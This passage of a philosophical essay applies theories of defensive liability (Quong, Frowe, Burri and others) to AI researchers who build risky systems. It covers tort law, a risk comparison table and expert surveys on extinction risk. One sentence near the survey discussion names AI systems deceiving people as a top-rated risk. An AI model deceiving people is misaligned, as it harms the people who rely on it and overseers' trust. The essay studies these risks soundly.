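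According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quong denies that it is unfair for people to lose rights by doing what their evidence gives them a duty to do. So on his account, a mother who attacks a man she reasonably believes is a child-killer is as liable as Resident. Whether she had a choice affects how much her situation resembles a gamble, but either way she treats an innocent man as if he had lost his rights.

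### Does Quong's reasoning protect Resident too?

Otsuka argues that Quong can't hold Resident liable while excusing Driver. According to Quong, the pedestrian has no right that Driver stay at home, because she can't reasonably demand it. But the twin can't reasonably demand that Resident hold back either, because Resident has every reason to believe that he will die unless he strikes first. Asking him to do nothing is asking far more than asking Driver to miss a film. So by Quong's own standard, the twin had no right against Resident's attack in those circumstances, and Resident didn't treat him as if he lacked a right he had.

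Otsuka also points out that everybody runs a very small risk that a conscientious person will mistake them for an attacker, just as everybody runs a small risk that a careful driver will hit them. Quong says that people can't reasonably demand that others avoid every tiny risk.

Quong replies that whether people in general have a right is a separate question from whether someone has lost it. What people can reasonably demand determines which rights they have. Whether a particular person has lost a right depends on what he has actually done, because people would have too little control over their rights if misleading evidence could remove them. The twin has a right not to be stabbed, as everyone does, and he doesn't lose it by knocking on a door.

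Otsuka accepts this for the sake of argument, but says that the unreasonable demand on Resident is a reason to deny that the twin ever had such a right. He also suggests that we ultimately care about control over our lives rather than control over our rights, and that we can lose control over our lives by having fewer rights to begin with as well as by losing the ones we have.

Quong might reply that mistaken self-defence differs from driving because its risks are less evenly spread. His defence of careful driving requires that the risks not fall disproportionately on some groups, whereas people whom others are quick to suspect face much more than their share of the danger from mistaken self-defence. But then Resident's liability would depend on patterns of suspicion across society, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Resident is liable because of how he treated one man.

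Otsuka thinks that both Driver and Resident are liable. Someone who kept Quong's view of rights but accepted the objection would have to say that neither is liable, which is close to the culpability account. Neither conclusion would help the unfounded researcher, because people can reasonably demand that she pay attention to evidence that she may be about to kill them.

Lang (2022), in *Defensive Liability and the Moral Status Account*, also argues that the contrast between Driver and Resident can't support Quong's account. He thinks Quong hasn't given enough moral reason to care whether people act as if others lacked rights. The pedestrian and the twin are both innocent people about to be killed by someone blameless, so it is hard to see why only the twin's killer should have lost any rights. Lang suggests taking much more minimal accounts of liability seriously. Such accounts have fewer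 conditions, so they would presumably make more researchers liable.

### Culpable people who escape liability

Christie's main objection is that some people who are clearly to blame don't meet Quong's conditions. In one case, a trolley is heading towards five people, but an obstacle on the track will stop it before it reaches them. Albert would see the obstacle if he looked properly, but he doesn't, and he diverts the trolley towards Betty. In a second version, he diverts it because he believes, without good reason, that Betty is liable. In a third, he diverts it because he hates her. Albert has the same evidence in all three versions, and it never makes diverting the trolley permissible.

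Quong would like to say of Albert, as he does of the speeding driver, that his act could be permissible only if the victim lacked a right. Christie replies that diverting the trolley could also be permissible if the five really seemed to be in danger. Betty would then keep her right, and saving the five would be the lesser evil.

Quong could insist that we keep the rest of Albert's evidence fixed. With the obstacle in plain view, only Betty's liability could justify sending the trolley towards her. Quong applies a similar rule to people whose acts are permissible on their evidence, by asking what would happen if we removed only the evidence of liability. But Christie argues that imagining Betty to be liable already changes the story, and he sees no principled reason to allow that change but not others.

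This objection applies to the unfounded researcher. Her work would be permissible if the public had no rights, but it would also be permissible if better tests had shown that her system was safe. Unless there is a reason to ignore the second possibility, Quong can't conclude that she acts as if the public had no rights. She seems instead to be careless about whether anyone is in danger, and his account isn't about that fault.

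In Christie's other, more extreme example, there is no visible obstacle, and Albert's evidence supports diverting the trolley to save the five. He ignores the evidence and diverts the trolley because he wants Betty dead, and the five were never in danger. On Quong's account he isn't liable, because he had a lesser-evil justification relative to his evidence. Christie says that in ordinary language Albert certainly treats Betty with less respect than he owes her. The counterpart in AI would be a researcher who wanted her system to kill people, although all her evidence wrongly suggested that it was harmless. She wouldn't be acting in good faith, so none of our four researchers is like her. But it is hard to believe that she could escape liability because of evidence she ignored, which suggests that Quong is wrong to give beliefs no role.

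### What defenders can know

Quong ignores beliefs partly because he thinks people shouldn't need access to other people's minds to know whether their rights are under threat. Christie replies that they often can't tell what evidence someone else has either. Suppose that the murderer's twin knows his brother has escaped and that the police have warned local people, but knocks on Resident's door anyway, to frighten him. This twin is liable because he is bluffing, but he looks exactly like the harmless one. Or suppose that Betty knows Albert's phone is a detonator and could stop him only by killing him. Albert is responsible for the threat only if he has the training to recognise the danger, and if he is a stranger, Betty doesn't know whether he does.

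Christie admits that the culpability account raises the same difficulty for defenders, since culpability is also hard to judge from outside. But he thinks the consequences are worse on Quong's account, because a defender who makes a reasonable mistake about somebody's liability becomes liable himself. Quong answers Christie in *The Morality of Defensive Force: Replies to Christie, Hecht, and Parry* (2023).

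This consequence matters for anyone considering force against AI researchers, because outsiders rarely know which test results a researcher has seen. Suppose a campaigner attacked a researcher on what looked like excellent evidence that she was liable. He would be in Resident's position, because his act would be permissible only if she had lost her rights. If she hadn't, she would not be liable to his attack, but he would be liable to whatever proportionate harm was necessary to stop him. If her own evidence had justified her work without assuming that anyone lacked rights, she would be in Driver's position. So on Quong's account, an honest mistake can make the campaigner liable but not the researcher.

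### Burri's alternative

Burri (2025), in *Respect for Rights and Liability to Defensive Harm*, also holds that people are liable because they disrespect others' rights, but she understands disrespect differently. She thinks a central purpose of rights is to specify what steps other people must take to avoid harming us. Because people have limited information, she makes these duties entirely subjective, so they concern how someone ought to deliberate and behave given what they are able to know. But the harm that rights protect us against is objective, so someone can suffer it even though everyone has done their duty to her. Burri argues that this is less paradoxical than it may seem.

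On this view, if Resident did everything he should have done with the information he had, he respected the twin's rights and isn't liable. Otsuka's objection seems to lead anyone who accepts Quong's approach to rights to this conclusion. Burri's view also fits the unfounded researcher better than Quong's does, because we only have to ask whether she took the precautions that someone with her information owed to the people she might harm, not whether she acted as if the public had no rights.

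Burri also gives defenders more protection than Quong does. On Burri's account, the extent of a disrespectful person's liability depends on what harm defenders reasonably perceive to be necessary and proportionate, given her conduct. If a researcher hid alarming results and regulators reasonably overestimated the danger, she couldn't complain that they had done more than the facts required.

Victor Tadros has also criticised the moral status account. He suggests that responsibility may play several different roles in the ethics of defence. If so, no single condition will explain every case.

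### "I thought it endangered no one"

David Clark's *"As If": Reasonable Mistakes and Defensive Liability* (2026), as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, raises two objections to Quong's account. They matter especially for AI because they concern two familiar defences of AI research. The first objection is that Quong bases liability only on mistakes about who has rights, when mistakes about whether an act endangers anyone also seem able to make people liable.

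Suppose an engineer is about to demolish a building. She searched it carefully and found nobody, but a man has since crept in to sleep. Her evidence makes it permissible to set off the charges because the building seems empty, not because anyone seems to have lost a right. On Quong's account she isn't liable, while Resident is. Yet both have made a reasonable mistake and are about to kill an innocent person. If anything, Resident has the better excuse, since he thinks his life is at stake and the engineer is only doing her job.

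Quong could accept this result. He thinks it is unreasonable to hold people liable for harm when they have given everyone's rights their proper weight, and the engineer has done so. People who are inclined to excuse Driver may not mind excusing her too. But then the well-founded researcher is not liable, however many people her system is about to kill.

A researcher whose belief is unfounded would defend herself in the same way, and just as sincerely. If Christie is wrong about careless people, Quong can answer that the researcher's evidence didn't support her claim. If Christie is right, the researcher may also escape liability, because she was mistaken about the danger and not about anyone's rights.

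### "I thought the alternative was worse"

Clark's second objection concerns people who wrongly believe they are choosing the lesser evil. They needn't deny that their victims have rights, so their mistake doesn't make them liable on Quong's account.

Suppose that a bystander has excellent evidence that a trolley is about to kill five people, and she diverts it towards a workman. The five turn out to be shop dummies. She is about to kill the workman without saving anyone, but she hasn't treated him as if he had no rights, so on Quong's account she isn't liable. The workman may still defend himself under his prerogative, but a passer-by who knows about the dummies would have to stay neutral. That seems wrong, since the passer-by would be free to help the twin against Resident.

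The lesser-evil researcher is like this bystander. She is liable on the responsibility account but not on Quong's, as long as her evidence supports her belief that others would do something worse. She can tell the public that they have a right against what she is doing and that she is overriding it for their own good. Someone who reasonably mistakes a harmless stranger for a murderer can't say anything like this.

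It is hard to see why a researcher should have more rights than Resident because she admits that she is overriding other people's rights. The people who would die if she were wrong have little reason to care that she counted their rights among the reasons against her work, while Resident gave the twin's right no weight.

Clark goes further and argues that the most plausible reading of "as if" supports Thomson's causal account. One reason he might be right is that, judged by the facts alone, someone who is about to kill an innocent person without justification is doing what would be permissible only if that person had no right to live. In that sense, the engineer and the bystander act as if their victims lacked rights just as much as Resident does, and so would all four researchers. Quong avoids this conclusion by judging how people act by their own evidence. He then needs a reason to use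 a person's evidence for that question but the facts when asking whether her victim still has a right. The reason he gives is his argument about control over rights, which Otsuka rejects.

The risk-accepting researcher can't use either of these defences. Like Driver, she relies on the risk being small and the benefits large. Whether she is liable on Quong's account therefore depends on whether these are a good enough reason to endanger people who have all their rights.

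## Does building risky AI treat other people as if they had no rights?

Quong exempts careful drivers from liability because he thinks careful driving is justified as a general practice. A researcher who accepts a small risk of catastrophe might claim the same exemption. Whether it applies to her depends on what makes a risky practice justified, and on whether building AI is more like driving a car or keeping a tiger.

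### Cars, tigers and frisbees

Quong thinks careful driving is justified because its risks don't fall disproportionately on some groups, the harm it does is incidental, and the risk is acceptable given the benefits everyone gets from driving. He says people without cars benefit too, because friends and bus drivers take them places, lorries bring the goods they buy, and their economies depend on roads. If a practice meets these conditions, nobody can reasonably demand that others give it up.

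Keeping tigers is what Quong calls an abnormally risky activity. Such activities may be permissible only if there is a fair way to distribute the costs when something goes wrong. For example, a government could use taxes to compensate people mauled by a careful owner's tiger.

Many activities, such as playing frisbee in the park, are less useful than driving and less dangerous than keeping tigers. For these activities, Quong asks what people can reasonably demand of each other. The answer depends partly on how important the activity is, how much someone would lose by not doing it, and whether either side had a real opportunity to avoid the situation. AI research may be far more important than frisbee, but a researcher who could work on something else has had a real opportunity to avoid endangering people, while the people she endangers have had no chance to avoid the danger.

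### Does frontier AI pass the test?

A catastrophe that killed everyone would spread its harm more evenly than road accidents do, since it would include the researchers and their families. Lesser catastrophes might spread harm less evenly. If a system disabled power grids, hospital patients and people in countries that couldn't afford repairs would suffer first. Quong's condition also leaves out reciprocity. Drivers endanger one another, but only a handful of companies build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems), so a few researchers would endanger everybody else.

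The harm would almost always be incidental. Frowe defines a risk as incidental when neither the risk nor the harm is the agent's goal or a means to it. In Russian roulette the risk is the goal, and Resident intends to save himself by hurting the man at his door. Researchers don't need anyone to die for their work to succeed. The exception would be work in which the danger was useful, such as building a system for a government to threaten its rivals with. Even then, the plan would not include an uncontrolled catastrophe.

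The condition about benefits is the hardest to judge. New medicines or cheaper expert advice could help people who never use an AI system, just as lorries help people who don't drive. But we know roughly how much good driving does and how many people it kills, because people have made billions of journeys. The benefits and dangers of future AI systems are mostly predictions. Quong also says that members of industrialised societies benefit from driving to a roughly equal degree. This would be hard to say of a system that made its owners rich and put other people out of work. And if safer methods could provide most of the same benefits, only the extra benefits of the risky method should count in its favour.

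So frontier AI research does fairly well on the first two conditions, and its defense depends on the third. Its defenders need the benefits to be large and widely shared and the risk to be low, and they have much less evidence for this than drivers do.

### Whose benefits count?

Frowe argued in 2022 that Quong's test is wrong even for driving, because it counts the risk of only the driver's own journey but the benefits of everyone's driving. Only the risk of his own journey counts because a driver can't defend setting out on an icy road by saying that driving is generally safe.

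Frowe thinks that only the good an act itself might do can justify the risk it imposes. She imagines a surgeon who must turn on the light in an operating theatre to save a patient's life, although power surges create a 1 in 100 chance that the switch will burn someone. The surgeon may turn it on, but her reason doesn't justify somebody else turning on a light at home, since the two acts are connected only by involving light switches. Similarly, a driver, a horse rider and a hunter who each impose a 1 in 100,000 risk on a pedestrian for an afternoon's fun have the same justification. The fact that other people drive buses doesn't make the driver's any stronger. And a man who is driving carefully to murder his wife isn't justified in imposing even a tiny risk on pedestrians.

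Frowe accepts that the burden of checking why people are driving may be a good reason to let everybody drive. But the burden of preventing unjustified risks doesn't make those risks justified.

If she is right, a researcher who is making a chatbot slightly more entertaining can't justify the risk by pointing to the cancer research that others do with similar systems. But a project that is itself likely to save many lives could be justified even if the industry as a whole is not.

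Frowe considers the argument that each road journey contributes to the benefits of all the others, because roads exist only if enough people use them. She answers that industrialised countries passed the necessary level of demand long ago. AI researchers can make this kind of argument more convincingly, because income from ordinary products can pay for research, and one system can help to build the next. But a researcher who claims some credit for later cures on these grounds should also accept some responsibility for later dangers.

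### Being willing to bear the costs

Frowe herself thinks people may impose risks on others for their own benefit only if they are willing to bear at least the foreseeable harms themselves. She calls this the internalisation model. It relies on distinguishing the right that someone not take a risk from the right not to suffer the harm if the risk materialises. Quong thinks that if you lack one, you lack the other. Frowe thinks a pedestrian can't reasonably demand that people stop driving, but can reasonably demand not to be the one killed in their accidents.

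In Frowe's example, the brakes fail on Bobby's car and it crashes into Alice's fence. Bobby did nothing wrong, but Alice wouldn't accept it if he refused to pay on the ground that driving benefits everybody. Frowe argues that if he owes her for the fence afterwards, she may also damage his car beforehand to protect the fence, if the damage is proportionate, without owing him anything. By the same reasoning, Driver is liable to defensive harm and may not fight back.

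Quong had anticipated this kind of view. He denies that liability rests on fairness, and he also objects that defensive force would distribute burdens poorly, because many victims can't defend themselves. If driving is permissible only when victims can shift the burden back to drivers, and only 40 per cent of victims can do so, it seems that a lot of driving should stop. Frowe replies that compensation and self-defence work together, so what matters is whether enough of the people at risk have some way to avoid bearing the full burden.

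Quong also worries that basing liability on risk would make too many people liable. A voter can foresee a tiny chance that the party she votes for will do something terrible, and a Red Cross doctor can foresee that a soldier he saves may go on to kill unjustly. Frowe answers that people who take a risk become liable only when the harm will otherwise happen and proportionate force against them would prevent it. So a researcher is liable only if her work really is going to cause the harm, not merely because her field is dangerous.

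### When nobody is left to compensate

Suppose a researcher sincerely accepts Frowe's condition and promises to pay for any harm she does. If the harm is human extinction, the promise is worthless, because there will be no victims or heirs left to pay and no courts to order payment. She would die too, but that wouldn't reduce the harm to anyone else.

Nobody can compensate a pedestrian killed in an ordinary accident either, although his family can receive something. Since Frowe lets people rely on prevention or compensation, a risky project isn't automatically ruled out when compensation is impossible, but its builders then have to rely on prevention alone.

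To be willing to bear the costs in the relevant sense, the researchers would have to let someone outside the project stop the work, and that person would need the power to do so and the ability to notice the danger in time. On Frowe's view, the researchers should also accept closure without compensation if the danger turned out to be real, just as Bobby would have to accept the damage to his car. A company that hid its test results from inspectors wouldn't meet this condition, however much insurance it bought. If nobody could recognise the danger in time, or if nobody could recall the system after its release, the public would have no way to avoid the costs and could reasonably demand that the project never start.

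Applied strictly, this reasoning would rule out any act with the slightest chance of ending the world, which is too strong if even turning on a light might have some absurdly small chance of doing so. More plausibly, the need for outside control grows with the risk. Quong's condition for tigers raises the same difficulty. If building frontier AI is abnormally risky, it needs a fair way of distributing the burden of any harm, and no tax can do that for extinction.

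### Strict liability and paying in advance

The legal counterpart of the tiger rule is strict liability in tort, the branch of law that lets people sue others for harm. Quong appeals to it against the culpability account because it makes even careful people pay for the harm they do. American law applies it to some abnormally dangerous activities and to keeping wild animals. Simons (2009), in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability*, asks whether any principle unites strict liability rules. The Restatement, the legal summary he examines, describes them as a range of specific doctrines rather than a single rule.

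Building frontier AI might qualify as an abnormally dangerous activity. According to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung's *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), American courts consider how great the risks are, how far reasonable care can reduce them, whether the activity is valuable on balance and whether it is common in the community. Only a few firms build frontier systems, and the risks could be unusually large. But courts are reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and they usually don't impose this kind of liability on manufacturers once a dangerous object has left their possession.

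Shavell (2024), an economist of law, finds that no other country he surveyed limits strict liability to uncommon activities. Because we don't find such differences between countries immoral, Christie thinks they support his view that strict liability rests on social agreement.

In AXRP's 2024 podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a law professor, proposes treating the training and deployment of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous. He recognises that nobody can sue after an extinction, and that no company could pay for some smaller disasters because, as he understands it, insurance policies currently stop at about 10 billion dollars. He therefore wants courts to award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the harm to the victim, when a system does limited harm in a way that could easily have been much worse. These damages would in effect make the company pay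 for the catastrophe it risked.

Weil gives the example of a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of causing extinction. The first risk amounts to 100 expected deaths and the second to about 8,000. At 10 million dollars a life, roughly the figure that American regulators use, the company would owe about 81 billion dollars, nearly all of it for the risk of extinction. That sum would be spread across the accidents for which people could actually sue.

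Charging developers punitive damages for smaller accidents comes closer than an ordinary promise of compensation to making them bear the cost of extinction, because they would pay while there were still people to receive the money. But it works only if smaller accidents come first and the company can afford the damages. Weil points out that current American law allows punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, so a careful company wouldn't face them unless the law changed.

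Paying compensation would not give researchers a right to carry on either. Frowe lets people who take risks share the cost of compensation through insurance, but she thinks victims also have a claim to prevent the harm and needn't accept money instead. If an AI company's project were about to kill people, the public could still insist on closing it, even if the company were fully insured.

### One risk, three measurements

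It matters how we measure a risk, as an example shows. The numbers are illustrative, although surveys have asked researchers for their own estimates. Suppose a project has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, and 1,000 researchers are equally responsible for it. Frowe's driver has a 1 in 100,000 chance of threatening a pedestrian's life, which for simplicity we can treat as a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing him.

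| | Risk of death to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Frowe's driver | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00001 |
| The whole project | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| One researcher's share | 1 in 10 million | 800 |

One researcher imposes on each person a hundredth of the risk of death that the driver imposes on a pedestrian, so if he may drive to the cinema, it seems that she may do her work. The whole project exposes each person to ten times the risk the driver imposes. That might still be tolerable, since a pedestrian passed by ten such drivers would face about the same danger. But one researcher's share of the project's expected deaths is 80 million times as great as the number expected from the driver's trip.

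The researcher's share of the risk to each person is the least convincing measure. If the company hired another 9,000 people, her share would fall to 1 in 100 million, but nobody outside the company would be safer. Dividing the risk among the researchers also means dividing the benefits, to be consistent. If she is responsible for a thousandth of the danger, she can claim only a thousandth of the good, and the balance between them is the same as for the whole project. Dividing the risk helps her only if she compares her share with the benefits of the entire project, or with the risks we accept from one driver. The first comparison makes the same mistake that Frowe finds in Quong's test.

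The choice between the other two measures is harder. The danger to each person, which is 1 in 10,000, seems the natural measure of what that person could reasonably demand, but it ignores how many other people are in danger. Imagine two journeys, one with a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a pedestrian and one with the same chance of causing an explosion that destroys a city. Each resident of the city faces the same risk as the pedestrian, but most of us would want a much better reason for the second journey. Quong's emphasis on reasonable demands suggests the individual measure, although his condition that the risk be acceptable given the benefits allows us to count the total.

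Counting expected deaths doesn't settle the matter against the project either, because its benefits could also be enormous. About 60 million people die every year, so a project with a good chance of postponing even a small fraction of those deaths could save more than 800,000 lives. But we would have to count only the lives that wouldn't be saved without it. If a safer project would find the same cures five years later, we would count only the people saved in those five years. The figure of 800,000 expected deaths also understates the loss, since extinction would prevent all future generations from existing.

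So the project could be justified on any of these measures if its benefits were large enough, but comparing one researcher with one driver can't show that it is.

### What follows for the four researchers

If the well-founded researcher's evidence puts the danger close to zero, she is like someone turning on a light, and on Quong's account she isn't liable. On Frowe's account, if the evidence left a small risk that the researcher knew about, she must bear the harm, as Driver must. Frowe takes no position on harm that nobody could foresee. Under strict liability, the researcher's company might have to pay in either case.

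The risk-accepting researcher most needs the excuse Quong gives drivers, but she has a weaker claim to it than they do. Her field's benefits are less certain, and few of the people it endangers impose a similar risk on her. If her work is abnormally risky, it can't meet Quong's condition about distributing costs when the risk is extinction. It would then be impermissible on her own evidence, and she would be liable for the same reason as his speeding driver. On his account, she avoids liability only if the risk is low enough and the benefits great enough to make her work more like driving. Frowe would hold her liable even then, since someone who imposes a permissible risk can still lack a right against bearing its costs.

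The lesser-evil researcher justifies her project by saying that it will prevent a worse one, rather than by appealing to the benefits of AI in general. Frowe judges each act separately, which suits this argument because preventing the harm the researcher hopes to avert would be a benefit of her own project. Quong judges practices, which suits it less well. If several companies each justify their work by pointing to the others, each may have good evidence for its claim even though the practice as a whole endangers everyone for no good reason.

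Frowe suggests that people may not have to bear the burden of risks they take when others have appointed them to carry out a shared duty, as with paramedics. Government employees who test dangerous systems might qualify. The lesser-evil researcher has appointed herself, so she probably doesn't. If she is wrong about the other developers, she is liable on Frowe's reasoning, but on Quong's account she is excused if her evidence supported her belief.

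The unfounded researcher can't use the comparison with careful driving. Quong excuses drivers whose evidence permits the journey, but her evidence doesn't permit the work. She is like someone who drives on an icy road because he hasn't noticed ice that anyone who looked would have seen. The fact that most journeys and most AI projects are safe doesn't help her. Quong would hold her liable, although Christie's objection about careless people may show that his account can't explain why. Frowe's model avoids this problem, because Frowe only has to show that the researcher took a foreseeable risk with other people's lives and that they shouldn't have to bear the harm. The company could also face legal trouble without a strict liability rule, since, as van der Merwe and colleagues explain, a developer whose carelessness injures people can already be liable for negligence.

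## What AI researchers believe about the danger and what their evidence supports

Every account of liability except Thomson's depends on what a researcher believes, what she could foresee or what her evidence supports. The four researchers are imaginary, but several organisations have asked real AI researchers how dangerous they think AI is, and people at the leading companies have written about their views. These answers and writings give a rough idea of how many people resemble each of the four.

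### What the largest surveys found

AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016 and published its latest results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that in December 2024 AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals the year before. About 10 per cent (2,052 people) replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 replies after removing people it had invited by mistake.

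One question was how likely future advances in AI are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The mean answer was 18 per cent and the median was 10 per cent. When AI Impacts pooled the answers to three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

The median was 5 per cent in AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). But the average has risen only from 16 to 18 per cent since then. People also tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 per cent when only a few of them change their minds.

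Small changes in the wording of a survey question can shift the answers as much as a year of AI progress. In 2023, respondents asked about the chance of extinction from AI in general gave a median of 5 per cent, while a different group, asked about extinction from humans being unable to control advanced AI systems, gave a median of 10 per cent. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. In the latest survey, the median respondent expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys.

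So an answer of 10 per cent measures only how worried someone is. But it does show that the person thinks the danger is a real possibility, which matters more for the responsibility account. Driver is liable on that account even though she couldn't have said exactly how likely her car was to go out of control.

Survey results also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience of an event at Harvard about AI risk, asked nearly the same question beforehand, gave a median answer of about 50 per cent, ten times the median among AI researchers in 2023. People who choose to attend such an event are presumably more worried than most, and people who choose to answer a survey may differ from those who ignore it.

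According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks its sample probably contains too few researchers from frontier companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues where it found its names. So the best survey is weakest for the people whose liability is most in question. Its answers also predate the events of 2025 and 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a newer survey, which the news site Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October 2026, but it had only 103 respondents. About 30 per cent found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would be a major risk to humanity within five years, another third found it somewhat plausible, and only 8 per cent found it not at all plausible.

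These results also leave out something the accounts of liability depend on, because AI Impacts asked about AI as a whole and not about the respondents' own work. A researcher can believe that AI has a 10 per cent chance of ending humanity while believing that her research on translation adds nothing to that risk, or even reduces it. She is aware of a danger, but Otsuka requires her to be aware that her own work is dangerous.

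### Researchers who worry about something else

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of a different sample, carried out in the summer of 2024. The team invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020 and analysed 4,260 replies. One open question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 per cent of those who answered it named existential risk. Malicious use, other misuse, misinformation and job losses all came up more often. On another question, 87 per cent said AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9 per cent said the risks are greater.

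These results are compatible with those of AI Impacts, because a researcher whose greatest worry is something else may still think there is a small chance of catastrophe. O'Donovan and colleagues also put worries about alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will do what people want, in a separate category, which accounted for another 4 per cent. In the AI Impacts survey, 83 per cent of respondents were substantially or extremely concerned that AI would make it easier to spread false information, and 46 per cent were as concerned about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

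The two groups have criticised each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts, which they describe as an organisation with a focus on existential risk, treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends its methods and puts the response rate of the other survey at 4 per cent, whereas O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 per cent. Both figures are correct in a way, because about 7.6 per cent of the people invited started the survey and 4.3 per cent gave the 4,260 replies that O'Donovan and colleagues analysed. Neither group can rule out that most of the people who didn't reply think differently.

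Some researchers think the catastrophic risk is negligible partly because they regard AI as a tool and think the danger comes from the people who use it. A respondent to O'Donovan and colleagues wrote of being "not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself" but about how people would use much less capable systems for their own benefit. Another complained that people don't recognise that current AI is a collection of statistical methods and isn't intelligent.

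A related reason is that present methods may never produce a system capable of causing a catastrophe by itself. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. Despite the progress of 2026, 52 per cent of respondents to the Cybernews survey said that general intelligence would require a fundamental breakthrough, while 22 per cent said that it already existed.

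Other sceptics object to the probabilities themselves. Nobody has observed a series of civilisations building advanced AI, so we cannot calculate how often it ends badly. O'Donovan and colleagues add that the people closest to a technology tend to be more uncertain about it than those slightly further away, so we should distrust confident assessments by people with a financial or political stake. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, critics also think that speculation about extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

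These reasons are serious, but they support different conclusions. If nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe, nobody can know that it is negligible. The claim that extinction is a distraction is about priorities, and it could be true even if the risk were substantial. The view that people are the real danger makes a rogue system less worrying but misuse more so. A researcher who holds this view and builds a system that terrorists then use can hardly say that she never thought of the danger. Whether she is liable would depend on how much it counts in her favour that other people did the killing.

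A researcher's best reason to believe her work is safe is doubt about what present methods can do. If those methods can't produce anything that would endanger millions of people, she needn't take precautions against it, any more than people need to before switching on a light. But she has to keep checking whether her reason still holds. Someone who concluded in 2022 that language models could never do original mathematics, and hasn't checked since, is relying on old evidence.

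Disagreement about the risk is also evidence. Informed people with much the same facts give estimates from almost nothing to 50 per cent, so it would be odd to say that anyone with a low estimate must have misread them. But a researcher who knows that half of her peers put the risk at 10 per cent or more has some reason to think she could be wrong. It may therefore be unreasonable for her to take no precautions at all, even if she reasonably believes that the danger is negligible.

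### Whom experts hold responsible

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks from AI. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the experts came from 37 countries and worked in universities, industry, government and civil society.

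The panel assigned most of the responsibility for addressing these risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. It judged users and the general public the most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues define responsibility by who is able to address a risk, who ought to, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen.

Responsibility for dealing with a threat is different from moral responsibility for the threat. The fire brigade is responsible for dealing with a fire it did nothing to start. The panel was also judging kinds of organisation, so its answer doesn't make any employee liable. That answer might help create the common understanding that Burri thinks is necessary before risk-takers can fairly bear the harm. But expecting a company to prevent a disaster is still very different from expecting its engineers to lose their rights if it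 fails.

The panel's probability estimates are more useful. The experts thought 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carried on as they were. The highest estimate was 21.5 per cent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as designing weapons or deceiving people. IDM notes that a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk management frameworks.

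But Saeri and colleagues' definition of "catastrophe" includes both more than a million deaths and a financial loss of more than 100 billion dollars, which a severe cyberattack might cause without killing anyone. Their figures therefore can't be compared with estimates of extinction. They mention an earlier forecasting tournament in which participants put the chance that AI will cause human extinction this century at roughly 3 per cent. They also warn that small changes to their definitions of the severity levels could have moved some risks across the 10 per cent line.

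The experts thought that practical precautions would make AI harms less severe, though five risks would remain above 10 per cent even with them. Burri's test depends on whether an activity requires precautions, so the panel's view that precautions would help matters more for the test than the exact percentages. The panel described such an activity when it named precautions and said the industry had not yet taken them. One panellist described a researcher who "develops AI with only technology in mind" and ignores whether anyone can understand the result. Such a researcher would be much like the unfounded researcher.

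### What people at the frontier companies have put in writing

A university researcher who applies existing AI methods to crop diseases might never have seen these figures. Someone at a frontier company would find it harder to avoid the subject, because people there have been writing about it for years.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* says in a single sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it in mid-2023. The statement gives no probability, so people could sign it while thinking that extinction was very unlikely, though they could hardly sign it if they thought the idea was ridiculous.

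In July 2026, AI company employees made a more specific statement in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Information Age's *'Superhuman' AI agents are actively stealing your data*, its more than 1,250 signatories include researchers and executives at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. They say that society may need "the option to buy time" to address emerging risks, and that the world lacks the tools to deliberately slow down the whole frontier. One signatory at Meta predicted that the present trend, if unmanaged, would "lead to unprecedented social and safety risks".

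The number of signatories doesn't show what share of the companies' staff agree. Some people may also have chosen not to sign for reasons unrelated to the danger, such as worries about their careers or a dislike of open letters. Signatories who want the option to slow down may not want to slow down now.

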